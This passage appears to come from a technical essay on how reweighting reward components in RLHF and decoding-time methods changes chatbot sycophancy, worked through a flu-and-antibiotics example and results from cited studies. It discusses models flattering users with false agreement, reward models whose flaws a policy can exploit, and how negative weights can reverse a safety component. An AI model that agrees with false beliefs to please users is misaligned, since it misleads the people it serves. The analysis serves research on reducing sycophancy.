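Suppose that, as in the earlier example, annotators choose the response scored as more sycophantic 55% of the time when all else is equal. In one dataset, the users hold false beliefs, like the flu patient. In another, the users are right, or are grieving and want some kindness, and the component scores warmth as flattery. The regression gives the same weight of −0.2 for both datasets. In either case, setting the weight to zero lowers the training metric by 0.005 nats per comparison, and flipping its sign lowers it by 0.020. But the change makes the first chatbot more honest, while it makes the second colder and readier to argue with people who are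 right.

Some evidence suggests that annotators reward sycophancy by mistake. In their test on misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between the persuasive replies and the corrections with explanations. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers had no beliefs of their own at stake in the conversation, so the most likely explanation for their mistakes is that they believed convincing falsehoods.

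Annotators who do have something at stake may be worse judges. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when someone judges answers to their own prompts, because people who share a misconception will prefer the reply that confirms it. The crowdworkers in Williams's study chose between replies to their own messages. If the conjecture is right, win rates based on such choices are also biased towards sycophancy, and a less sycophantic policy could lose on both accuracy and win rate. A good result would not rule out sycophancy either. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in tests with users but turned out to be sycophantic.

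To create a mistaken preference in their training data, Li and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." at the start of responses in 40% of the comparisons, attaching it to the preferred response 70% of the time. They tested on clean comparisons and on versions where only the rejected responses began with the phrase. A reward model trained to ignore the phrase was right 88.0% of the time overall, against 83.6% for an ordinary one. So removing a mistaken preference can raise accuracy when the test data don't share the mistake. But accuracy also rose, from 86.1% to 88.7%, when the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses and so didn't indicate which was better. More than half of the gain may therefore have had nothing to do with sycophancy. A stock phrase is also an easy case, because ignoring it loses nothing of value.

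Most traits have some value that a change of weights can lose. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often have good reason to prefer longer answers, which may give fuller explanations, and that users sometimes ask for them. They interpret the seven-point drop in their table as the loss of a shortcut, but a model that no longer gave weight to thoroughness would show the same drop. The higher win rates they report make the loss of a shortcut the more likely explanation.

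Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, score concise wrong answers above correct ones. The equivalent for sycophancy would be a chatbot that contradicts users who are right. A test made up entirely of false beliefs, like Sharma and colleagues' 266 misconceptions, would not detect this.

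## When does a change of weight reduce the unwanted trait?

Raising a component's weight reduces an unwanted trait if, among the policy's current replies to the same prompt, those with the trait tend to score lower on that component. Developers more often check whether the component usually ranks a good reply above a bad one, or whether its average score rises after retraining. The trait can get worse even when the component passes both checks.

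### The ideal policy at given weights

Let π be the ideal policy, which maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Moving a sliver of probability onto a response y gains its reward, R(y), and costs (1/β)[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] through the penalty. At the optimum this net gain must be the same for every response, because otherwise shifting probability towards the response with the larger gain would improve the objective. Therefore

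R(y) − (1/β) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = the same constant for every y

Solving for π(y), and writing the reward as a weighted sum, gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(β(w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y))) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The usual name for this is an exponential tilt. With β = 1, an extra point of total reward makes a response about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others.

The formula sets two limits on what re-weighting can do. If the reference policy sometimes agrees with a false belief, the new policy sometimes will too, however large the weight against agreeing, because an exponential never reaches zero. If the reference policy never corrects the flu patient, no weight will make the new policy correct them.

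Shapira and colleagues expect standard reinforcement learning to come close to this policy when it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

### The covariance rule

Suppose a developer raises the weight wᵢ slightly. In the logarithm of the formula, the reward term grows at the rate βrᵢ(y), while ln Z grows at β times the policy's average score on component i. Each response's probability therefore changes at the rate

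π(y) × β × (rᵢ(y) − average rᵢ)

Responses that score above the policy's current average on the component become more probable, and the rest become less probable. Let g(y) measure the trait, for example 1 if a response agrees with a false belief and 0 if it does not. Multiplying each response's g by its change in probability, and adding up, gives

rate of change of average g = β × Cov(g, rᵢ)

The covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, taken here over the policy's own responses at the current weights. It is positive if the quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Shapira and colleagues prove the rule for a change in β, where the covariance is between the trait and the total reward. The same steps prove it for a change in a single weight.

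If g is the component itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. So raising a component's weight never lowers its average score, and raises it unless the component gives all the policy's replies the same score. This holds even if the component is bad or produces random numbers. A higher sycophancy score after retraining therefore shows that the training worked, but not whether the model's sycophancy changed.

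By the same rule, raising wᵢ has the side effect of lowering the average score on any component j that has a negative covariance with component i. Covariance is symmetric, so a small increase in the candour weight lowers the pleasantness score as much as an equal increase in the pleasantness weight lowers the candour score. If the weights have to sum to one and the developer moves weight from j to i, the trait changes at a rate of β × [Cov(g, rᵢ) − Cov(g, rⱼ)]. The trait can then fall even if component i is unrelated to it, because j rewarded the trait and now has less weight.

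With many prompts, the covariance has to be computed across replies to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Pooling all the replies can give the wrong sign. Suppose a candour component gives high scores to any reply about medicine, and medical questions also attract the most false agreement. In the pooled data, replies that falsely agree would score higher on candour, even though they might score lower than other replies to the same question.

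The covariance between a trait and the total reward is the weighted sum of the trait's covariances with the reward's components. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy become less common under a reward that favours agreement, since the other terms in the sum can outweigh the agreement term. Correcting a weight like the one Williams found will reduce sycophancy if the more sycophantic replies to a prompt score lower on the sycophancy component. Williams did not check this on the trained policies.

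### Three replies to the flu patient

Suppose the chatbot can agree that antibiotics cure flu, correct the patient politely, or correct the patient curtly. The reference policy gives these replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their pleasantness scores are 1, 0.6 and 0, and their candour scores are 0, 1 and 1. The pleasantness weight is 2 and β is 1.

| Candour weight | Agrees | Corrects politely | Corrects curtly | Mean pleasantness |
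|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 20% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 53% | 39% | 8% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 29% | 59% | 12% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 0.51 |

At a candour weight of zero, the covariance between agreeing and candour is −0.18, so the rule predicts that agreement will initially fall at a rate of 18 percentage points per unit of weight. Over the first full unit, agreement falls by 22 points because the rate increases as the policy approaches an even split.

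With a weight of zero, the chatbot still agrees 76% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference policy, because the pleasantness component rewards agreement. Similarly, setting a sycophancy weight to zero can leave a model more sycophantic than its reference policy if another component favours flattery.

Five in six corrections are polite at every candour weight in the table, because the candour reward gives polite and curt corrections the same score. Curt replies become more common as the weight rises only because corrections do. Pleasantness falls for the same reason and levels off at 0.50, the average for corrections alone.

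The developer could also lower the pleasantness weight. Cutting it from 2 to 1, with the candour weight still at zero, reduces agreement from 76% to 65% and mean pleasantness from 0.88 to 0.80. This loses about 40% more pleasantness per point of agreement removed than raising the candour weight to 1, because it also weakens the incentive to choose a polite correction over a curt one.

Now suppose the candour component is faulty and scores the three replies at 0.6, 0.5 and 0, perhaps because its judge scores a confident tone as candour. At the starting weights, agreeing replies score 0.6 and corrections average 0.42, so the covariance is positive. Raising the component's weight to 2 increases agreement from 76% to 81%. The component's average score also rises from 0.56 to 0.57, so a developer tracking it would see a small improvement.

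The sign of the covariance can depend on the policy. Suppose the component scores agreeing at 0.6, the polite correction at 0.75 and the curt one at 0. Under the reference policy, two in five corrections are curt, so corrections average 0.45, and giving the component a weight of 1 raises agreement from 50% to 52%. Under the policy with a pleasantness weight of 2, most corrections are polite, so they average 0.62, and the same weight lowers agreement from 76% to 74%. A developer should therefore measure the covariance on replies from the policy trained with the old weights, even if the new training run starts again from the reference policy, because the goal is to compare the results of the old and new weights.

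### Why a large change can do the opposite of a small one

The covariance rule gives the slope at the current weights. For a change of any size Δ in the weight wᵢ, the formula for the ideal policy gives

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(βΔrᵢ(y))

Re-weighting is thus another exponential tilt, but of the old policy instead of the reference policy. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers such tilts. They state it for training that starts at the reference policy and uses the total reward. In that case, the trait changes by exactly Cov(g, exp(βR))/Z, where the covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses.

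For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues' result can be applied to re-weighting by comparing the average of exp(βΔrᵢ) over the old policy's replies with the trait to the average over those without it. The trait becomes more common exactly when the first average is larger. For a small change in weight, it is enough to compare the two groups' plain average scores. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these scores the mean reward gap.

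An exponential average gives extra influence to very high scores, so it can rank two kinds of reply differently from a plain average. Suppose the old policy agrees half the time, and a candour component scores every correction at 1. It scores nine in ten agreeing replies at 0 and the rest, which are especially eloquent, at 3.

| β × increase in weight | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
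| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 85% |

This component ranks a correction above an agreeing reply in 90% of pairs, and corrections have the higher average score, 1 against 0.3. A small increase in its weight works as intended, but a large one fills the output with eloquent false agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reverse can also happen, where weak optimisation increases agreement and strong optimisation then reduces it because a few rare corrections score very highly. Testing a small change in weight therefore can't establish what a large change will do.

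Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the effect of small changes in weight. Shapira and colleagues show that agreeing replies can beat corrections in nearly every comparison and still have the lower average score, if a few of them score extremely badly. Very low scores matter less as the change grows, because the exponential of a large negative number is close to zero and can't fall below it, while the exponential of a very high score has no upper limit.

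The size of the effect also depends on p, the share of replies that have the trait at the start. In the exact formula, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is largest when the policy is evenly split. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model which is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy for optimisation to amplify. The same factor slows the removal of a trait that is already very common. If a policy agrees with the user 99% of the time, and the component scores corrections one point higher than agreement, the product of β and the weight has to rise by 4.6 before agreement falls to 50%.

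### Selection instead of training

Best-of-N follows a similar rule based on ranks. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. For y to be returned, the other N − 1 draws must all score below it, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1) if there are no ties. Any of the N draws can be the winner. Shapira and colleagues therefore find that the trait changes by

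N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

again over the reference policy's responses. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β, since the covariance depends more and more on the highest-scoring responses.

Only the order of the responses by total reward matters, so doubling all the weights has no effect, and a small change in one weight may have no effect either. With the three replies to the flu patient and N = 4, the chatbot agrees 94% of the time at any candour weight below 0.8. At 0.8, the polite correction overtakes agreement in total reward, and the rate of agreement drops to 24%. Real replies have many different scores, so the rate would change more gradually.

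### What Shapira and colleagues measured

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour false agreement. They used questions with known answers, mostly from the factual benchmarks TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to put accuracy first. They then scored the replies with three public preference models.

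The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar for all three preference models, even though they ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model, which had been trained on example answers but not on preferences. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, since the gap came from one model's replies and predicted how sycophancy changed in another's.

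Shapira and colleagues also compared the second model with a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and found the public version more sycophantic. This is a less direct test, because they used an existing checkpoint instead of training a policy on the preference models whose gaps they had measured.

The size of the gaps is less certain than their effect. The two instructions produced replies that may differ in warmth, confidence and length as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The covariance rule applies to the mixture of replies a policy produces unprompted, and forcing half the replies to agree gives a different mixture. Each preference model gave only a single overall score, and a separate component for sycophancy might do better or worse.

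Still, because the covariance differs between prompts, changing one weight for all of them can make sycophancy worse on some. The average covariance can be negative while a third of the prompts have a positive one. Overall sycophancy would then fall, but it would rise on those prompts. Breaking the results down by topic, or by how the user expresses the belief, would show this.

### Why equal steps in weight give unequal steps in behaviour

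In the table for the flu patient, raising the candour weight from 1 to 2 lowers agreement by 24 points, but raising it from 4 to 5 lowers it by only 3. Agreement falls to 50% at a weight of about 1.1, to 25% at 2.2, to 5% at 4.1 and to 1% at 5.7. A developer who tries a few evenly spaced weights may see one large drop and several settings that behave almost identically.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, describe this unevenness for two objectives with weights w and 1 − w. As w goes from 0 to 1, the best policy moves along the Pareto front from one end to the other. Its traversal speed is the distance it covers on the front per unit of weight. They derive a formula for this speed in a bandit problem, where the policy makes a single choice and receives a reward. A chatbot answering one prompt fits this description if the whole reply counts as the choice. With β as optimisation strength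 (they use β for its inverse), the speed is

β × √(w² + (1 − w)²) × Var(r₁ − r₂)

The square root only varies between 0.71 and 1, so most of the unevenness comes from the variance. The variance is large when the policy spreads its probability over replies that make very different trade-offs, and close to zero when almost all of its replies make similar ones. Distance here is measured in the two objectives that training maximises, each an average score minus the KL penalty.

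Adding up the speed from 0 to w and dividing by the total for the whole front gives a cumulative curve, which shows the fraction of the front covered by weights from 0 to w. Someone who wants five evenly spaced policies can choose the weights where the curve reaches 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. In a bandit, one can calculate the curve from estimated rewards, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

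There is no such shortcut for a language model, so Jiang and colleagues build the curve by training policies at evenly spaced weights, measuring both objectives for each, and adding up the straight-line distances between neighbouring results. They fit a smooth curve through these totals, use it to choose new weights, continue training, and repeat. Each round moves the curve only part of the way towards the new estimate, so that noisy measurements don't cause large swings in the weights.

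One test of this used a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. One reward was for the quality of the summary and the other for faithfulness to the facts. With six evenly spaced weights, the longest gap between neighbouring policies was 5.9 times the shortest. With the adjusted weights and the same amount of training per policy, the ratio was 2.9, though it varied widely between batches of test prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The standard deviation of the gaps relative to their mean, a steadier measure, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. In a simple game that trades treasure against travel time, the gaps were much more uneven at first, and the ratio fell from 17 to about 1.5.

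Policies spaced evenly along the front may not be spaced evenly in the trait, because the front consists of component scores. If the candour component were faulty, Jiang and colleagues' method would produce a series of policies that each agree a little more than the last. A developer with an independent measure of sycophancy could build the cumulative curve from that measure, but would have to evaluate each policy separately.

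### Components on different scales

The covariance rule can also be written as

β × correlation(g, rᵢ) × SD(g) × SD(rᵢ)

where SD is the standard deviation among the policy's replies to the same prompt. A component scored from 0 to 100 therefore moves behaviour a hundred times as fast, per unit of weight, as the same component scored from 0 to 1. Equal weights do not mean equal priorities unless the scores have similar spreads. Adding a constant to all of a component's scores has no effect, because it cancels in Z.

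The same change in weight can move the solution a different distance along the front when the scale of an objective changes. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which they can rescale one objective without changing the front. When both objectives have the same scale, a weight of 0.5 on the first objective gives the solution halfway along the front. When the first objective's scale is three times as large, a weight of 0.5 gives a solution three quarters of the way along, and a weight of 0.25 gives the halfway point.

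An obvious remedy is to divide each component by its standard deviation before choosing weights, as Go and colleagues did before their regression. The divisor should then stay fixed, because recalculating it for each new policy changes the effective weight even if the configured weight stays the same. Using a separate standard deviation for each prompt causes a similar problem, because it amounts to using a different optimisation strength for each one. Shapira and colleagues avoided this in their calculations by subtracting each prompt's average score without rescaling the scores.

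### Can a weighted sum reach every trade-off?

Several recent papers argue that fixed weights cannot reach some of the best trade-offs. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that fixed weighted sums provably miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, where the front curves inwards. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim. If it applied to chatbots, a developer might try every possible weight and never find the best compromise between candour and pleasantness.

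On a chart with one objective on each axis, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. Maximising the sum pushes this line outwards until it touches the last achievable outcome. The line can touch outcomes where the front bulges outwards, but not those in a hollow.

Suppose three policies have average pleasantness and candour scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The balanced policy is on the Pareto front because neither of the others beats it on both scores. But no weights will select it, because if the weights add up to one, its weighted sum is always 0.4, while the better of the other two always reaches at least 0.5.

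But a policy that tosses a coin to choose between the two extremes averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced policy on both scores. So if policies can randomise, the balanced one is no longer on the front and the hollow disappears. Language models normally randomise, because they sample their replies from a probability distribution.

Jiang and colleagues give conditions under which weighted sums reach the whole front. The policies must have a one-to-one description in which a blend of two policies always does better on every objective than the average of the two separately. For single replies, the probabilities themselves provide this description. Blending two policies blends their average scores exactly and brings the KL penalty below the average of the two. For tasks with many steps, they use the share of time a policy spends on each action in each situation, and require the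 policy to visit every situation often enough. Under these conditions, each weight setting has exactly one best policy, and every policy on the front is best for some setting.

With the KL penalty, the ideal chatbot in the flu example agrees less often as the candour weight rises, and the change is smooth. Without the penalty, it would always agree at weights below 0.8 and always correct politely at weights above 0.8. Agreeing half the time would be optimal only at exactly 0.8, where every mix of the two responses scores equally well. Training without the penalty should therefore produce more abrupt changes if it runs for long enough. The guarantee also assumes a fixed optimisation strength, because a different β gives a different front.

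Lu and colleagues consider another kind of policy. They attribute the problem to the complicated relationship between a network's parameters and its objectives. That relationship is not convex, but the shape of the front depends on which outcomes are achievable, not on how parameters encode them. If a network could represent every probability distribution over replies, its front would have no hollows. A real network can't, and a single network may be unable to reproduce a blend of two networks of the same size, so hollows are possible. Training can also get stuck before it reaches the best policy for a given weighting, which may look the same as a hollow from the outside.

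Lu and colleagues don't establish which of these happened, if either did. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and their method of adjusting the weights during training beat all three fixed settings they tested. However, three settings are a small sample of the possible weights. They also report that some objectives are learned faster than others, so shifting effort away from an objective that has stopped improving could help even on a front with no hollows.

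Another of their methods keeps the ratios between the weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward when a checkpoint extends the front. With GRPO and weights that favored accuracy, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, and answers became shorter and clearer. With balanced weights, accuracy fell slightly. Since the ratios never change, these results provide little evidence about trade-offs that fixed ratios can't reach. In standard GRPO, the multiplier should cancel out, as any common factor does.

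Hollows in the front matter when the available policies are limited. Jiang and colleagues tested two artificial fronts that curve inwards and allowed no mixing. Sixteen evenly spaced weights in a weighted sum produced only the two end points, whereas Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome, produced 16 different solutions. Similarly, when a developer must choose one of a few finished models, a good compromise may not be the best option under any weighted sum. By contrast, a flexible policy trained with a KL penalty can reach every trade-off on its front through some weighted sum.

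He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, object to fixed weights because weighted sums can neglect some objectives and the outcome depends heavily on weights that are often chosen subjectively. Their algorithm calculates the balance itself and stops where no small change in the parameters would improve every objective at once. But a Pareto front has many such points, and the model may be very sycophantic at some of them. The outcome's dependence on the weights is useful to someone trying to correct a trait.

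Bao and colleagues also object that a weighted sum lets a high score on one value make up for a serious violation of another, and this holds whatever the shape of the front. In the flu example, enough pleasantness can always make up for some false agreement. If the candour scores are right, a large enough candour weight can bring the rate of false agreement below any limit above zero. But at a weight of 5, one patient in fifty is still told that antibiotics cure flu. If even that is unacceptable, the developer needs a rule that blocks such replies.

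## Can new weights be applied while a finished model generates answers?

New weights that act during generation can choose among a finished policy's complete replies or shift the probability of each next word.

### Re-ranking complete replies

Best-of-N applies the weights only after every component has scored all N replies, so a developer who stores the component scores can try any number of weightings on the same replies.

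Suppose the chatbot has written five replies to the flu patient. The pleasantness weight is 1, and the last four columns show each reply's total reward at different candour weights, with the highest in each column in bold.

| Reply | Pleasantness | Candour | Weight 0 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 1 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1.0 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agrees, with a caveat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | **1.02** | 1.20 | 2.70 |
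| Corrects politely | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | **1.60** | 6.60 |
| Corrects curtly | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 1.20 | **6.70** |
| Avoids the question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

One round of sampling gives four different winners. The evasive reply can't win with any positive weights, because the polite correction beats it on both components. For 1,000 test prompts with 16 replies each and 13 components, as in Williams's system, there are 208,000 stored scores, and trying another weighting takes a moment on a laptop. Live use takes more compute, since the model must generate N replies for every new prompt.

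Best-of-N can only choose among the replies it samples, so it often misses rare ones. If the policy corrects the flu patient in 1% of replies, a batch of 16 contains no correction 85% of the time. This falls to 53% with 64 replies and 8% with 256.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give evidence of how much the source of the answers matters. SLOP, short for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", is a formula that raises each model's probability to a power, which acts as that model's weight, and multiplies the results together. They had four small language models score answers to school maths problems, and drew all the answers from one model at a time. For each source, they scored the answers to 200 problems once, then fitted the weights to the stored scores and the known solutions. The table gives accuracy on other problems, averaged over runs with 20 to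 200 answers per problem.

| Model that wrote the answers | One answer | Best answer after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% |

Re-ranking helped the weaker models a great deal. But even with Phi-3.5-mini among the judges, none of the other three reached the accuracy Phi-3.5-mini had without re-ranking.

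The SLOP formula also avoids double counting, an easy mistake to make when re-weighting. It subtracts the score of the model that wrote the answers, because sampling from that model already accounts for it. Replies from a finished policy also already reflect the old weights. Soft best-of-N, a variant of best-of-N, picks one of the N replies at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). As N grows, its output approaches an exponential tilt of the sampling policy, so the exponent should contain only the change in weights to get from the old policy to the new one.

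In the flu example where the sycophancy weight rises from −0.3 to +0.3, applying the change of 0.6 lowers false agreement from 55% to 27%, the same as retraining. If the developer instead applies the whole new reward to the old policy's replies, the two sycophancy weights cancel to zero and every other component counts twice, so false agreement falls only to 31%. The whole new reward is correct when the replies come from the reference policy.

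### Steering each token

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Under the new weights, the ideal probability of the next token is

new probability ∝ old probability × average of exp(β × change in reward)

where the average covers all the ways the old policy might finish the reply after that token. There are far too many to list, so practical methods replace the average with an estimate. If qᵢ is component i's score for the reply so far plus a candidate token, and wᵢ is its weight (or the change in its weight, if the policy has already trained on the old ones), the usual rule is

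new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β(w₁q₁ + … + wₙqₙ))

The qᵢ are hard to get because ordinary preference models learn to score complete replies. A reply that starts with "Antibiotics" could turn out to be either a false claim or a correction. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on two earlier solutions. ARGS applies the preference model directly to the unfinished text. Controlled Decoding trains a small predictor on the base model's own replies to estimate the score the finished reply will get.

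A later method, GenARM, trains a separate token-level reward model for each objective and adds up their outputs using the new weights. *PARM* (2025) describes a single reward model that takes the weights as an input, which reduces the compute needed for generation. The paper also argues that combining separately trained reward models can produce a balance the user did not ask for.

### Combining models trained on one component each

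Multi-objective decoding does not need reward models during generation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from one policy per component, each trained from the same reference policy with the same KL penalty. If training succeeds, the policy for component i, πᵢ, is the usual exponential tilt, so the ratio πᵢ(y)/π_ref(y) is proportional to exp(βrᵢ(y)). Substituting these ratios into the formula for the ideal policy under a weighted sum gives

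π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π₁(y)/π_ref(y))^w₁ × … × (πₙ(y)/π_ref(y))^wₙ

When the weights add up to one, the reference policy cancels:

π_new(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ

This is exact for whole replies, but in practice Shi and colleagues approximate it one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities.

An invented example shows the error when tokens are sampled. A pleasantness policy and a candour policy both begin half of their replies with "Rest" and half with "Antibiotics". After "Rest", they continue identically. After "Antibiotics", the pleasantness policy has a 90% chance of saying they will help, and the candour policy has a 90% chance of saying they won't. At equal weights, the formula for whole replies gives "Antibiotics" a 37.5% chance, because the two policies disagree about what follows it. The token-by-token version gives it 50%, because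 it uses only the probability of the word itself, which is the same under both policies. The false claim that antibiotics will help then appears in 25% of replies instead of about 19%. Always taking the top token has a related weakness, because the best reply may not begin with the best first word.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) avoid the mismatch in image generators by defining the training objective separately for each step of generation (*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*). Combining models step by step is then exact for that objective, but not for the one that scores whole outputs.

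To correct a single weight, a developer wouldn't need a policy for every component. By the same algebra, increasing the weight on component i by Δ gives

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) × (πᵢ(y)/π_ref(y))^Δ

so the finished policy, the reference policy and one policy trained on component i are enough. The last two might even be small models. In proxy-tuning, which Shi and colleagues show to be closely related, the difference between a small model before and after training steers a much larger one.

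This method depends on the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues give an example with four replies. One is the best for the first component and the worst for the second, and another is the reverse. Of the remaining two, one is fairly good on both components and the other is mediocre on both. Without a penalty, the policy trained for each component always gives that component's best reply. The policies' probabilities then don't show which of the remaining two replies is the good compromise, so no way of combining the probabilities can reliably pick it out. Developers who train without the penalty would therefore have trouble using this method.

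In tests with Llama-2-7B models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multi-objective decoding at equal weights achieved 12.8% more total reward than parameter merging, but it was worse than full retraining at balancing harmlessness with humour. The combined models can differ in size if they divide text into the same tokens. A 7B coding model alone scored 41.7 on coding and 33 on school maths. Combining it with two 13B chat models, at weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, raised those scores to 45.1 and 44.

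Negative weights also work. With all the weight on helpfulness, one pair of models scored 7.28 for helpfulness and −8.26 for harmlessness. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, helpfulness was 7.49 and harmlessness fell to −14.88, while parameter merging at the same weights just repeated a single word. In principle, a developer could train a policy to flatter and then give it a negative weight to reduce flattery. The experiment also shows a danger, since anyone who can set the weights can reverse the effect of a safety component.

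### Replacing the weighted sum with a game

In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that a weighted sum hides conflicts between objectives. Their method, CAGE, treats each objective as a player that offers the language model incentives to choose particular tokens. For each of the 50 most probable tokens, an objective can offer anything from zero up to its weight times its score for that token. It gains when the model favours tokens it values, but the incentives it gives are subtracted from that gain. The usual exponential tilt then shifts the model's probabilities towards tokens with larger total incentives. An algorithm adjusts each objective's offers in turn until none can do better by changing its own, then repeats the process for the next token.

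With Alpaca-7B and two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, CAGE reached a hypervolume of 261, against 103 to 114 for PARM, GenARM and multi-objective decoding. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of results covers, so higher is better. With three objectives, CAGE was only slightly ahead of GenARM, at 7.26 against 7.17.

The large gain is hard to interpret. The same two reward models supplied the initial rewards and graded the results, so it is unclear from the grades whether CAGE was exploiting the reward models' mistakes. The game also changes the optimisation strength. Chen and colleagues prove that its outcome maximises the ordinary weighted sum minus two penalties. One is the KL penalty multiplied by the number of objectives, and the other stops any token's probability from falling too far. A comparison at equal distance from the base model would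 show how much the game itself contributes.

### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

A developer may have no component for the trait at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, derive one from the language model itself, using a preference stated in words. They treat the model's reward as the sum of a part for answering the question and a part for respecting the preference, and then change the weight on the second part. The resulting score for a reply y is

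ln P(y | question) + λ × [ln P(y | question and preference) − ln P(y | question)]

The term in brackets measures how much more probable the reply becomes when the prompt includes the preference. At λ = 1, the score is the model's ordinary log-probability. The default is λ = 20. If adding the preference raises one reply's log-probability from −50 to −48 and another's from −40 to −39.5, the first scores −10 and the second −30 at the default setting. The first therefore ranks higher, even though it is far less likely without the preference.

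REAR's best-of-N version generates 16 replies with the preference in the prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A second version searches a tree of partial replies, making a choice after each line. On a test of following stated preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.0 normally and 69.0 when it judged its own 16 replies by answering yes or no. REAR raised the score to 74.1 with best-of-N and 77.7 with the tree search. On a benchmark with more detailed preferences, best-of-N raised the score only from 75.3 to 76.3.

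Raising λ helps only up to a point. In the first test, best-of-N scored 71.9 at λ = 3, 74.1 at 20 and 71.4 at 50. Zhang and colleagues also used a preference for factual grounding to reduce a vision-language model's hallucination rate on questions about images from 28.1% to 21.9%.

Someone could try the same with a preference for being corrected when wrong. But the main benchmarks test whether the model gives users what they say they want, which is weak evidence that it would contradict them. The score also can't supply knowledge, so no value of λ will help a model that has learned that antibiotics cure flu.

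*MATO* uses the same kind of probability ratio for each token, with one prompt per objective, and changes the weights as the reply grows. It lowers the weight of objectives that the text already serves well and raises the weight of neglected ones. The weights halfway through a reply may therefore differ from the ones the user chose. With Llama-3.1-8B, 73% of MATO's replies satisfied all four of a user's preferences, compared with 66% when the prompt simply listed them.

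### Conditioning on properties

The methods above apply weights to scores. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) train a model to produce outputs with requested properties and supply a reward only when the model is in use. The outputs are molecules written as text strings, with properties such as molecular weight and solubility in fat.

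At the time of use, they draw a set of property lists from real molecules and calculate the reward for each list. They subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation to get r̂. The log-probability of each next token then shifts by

γ × average over the lists of r̂ × [ln P(token | list) − ln P(token)]

where γ sets the strength. Tokens typical of high-reward lists become more probable, and tokens typical of low-reward lists become less so. The reward can be any function of the properties. It could, for instance, favour a weight near 400 and penalise molecules on both sides, which a weighted sum of the properties can't do.

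Peysakhovich and Berman tested 24 rewards. On their scale, 0 is the unguided model and 1 is the reward for the best property list they could specify. The average score was 0.16 with two lists, 0.44 with eight and 0.56 with 64. Running reinforcement learning separately for each reward reached 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.76 after 2,000. Asking for the best list averaged 0.73, but it failed badly when that list combined properties that rarely occur together.

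The researchers chose molecules because they found few real trade-offs in standard preference data for language models. Qualities such as helpfulness and humour were mostly independent, and harmful replies were rare. A chatbot version would also need training data labelled for sycophancy, so only developers who plan ahead could use it.

### Cost and range

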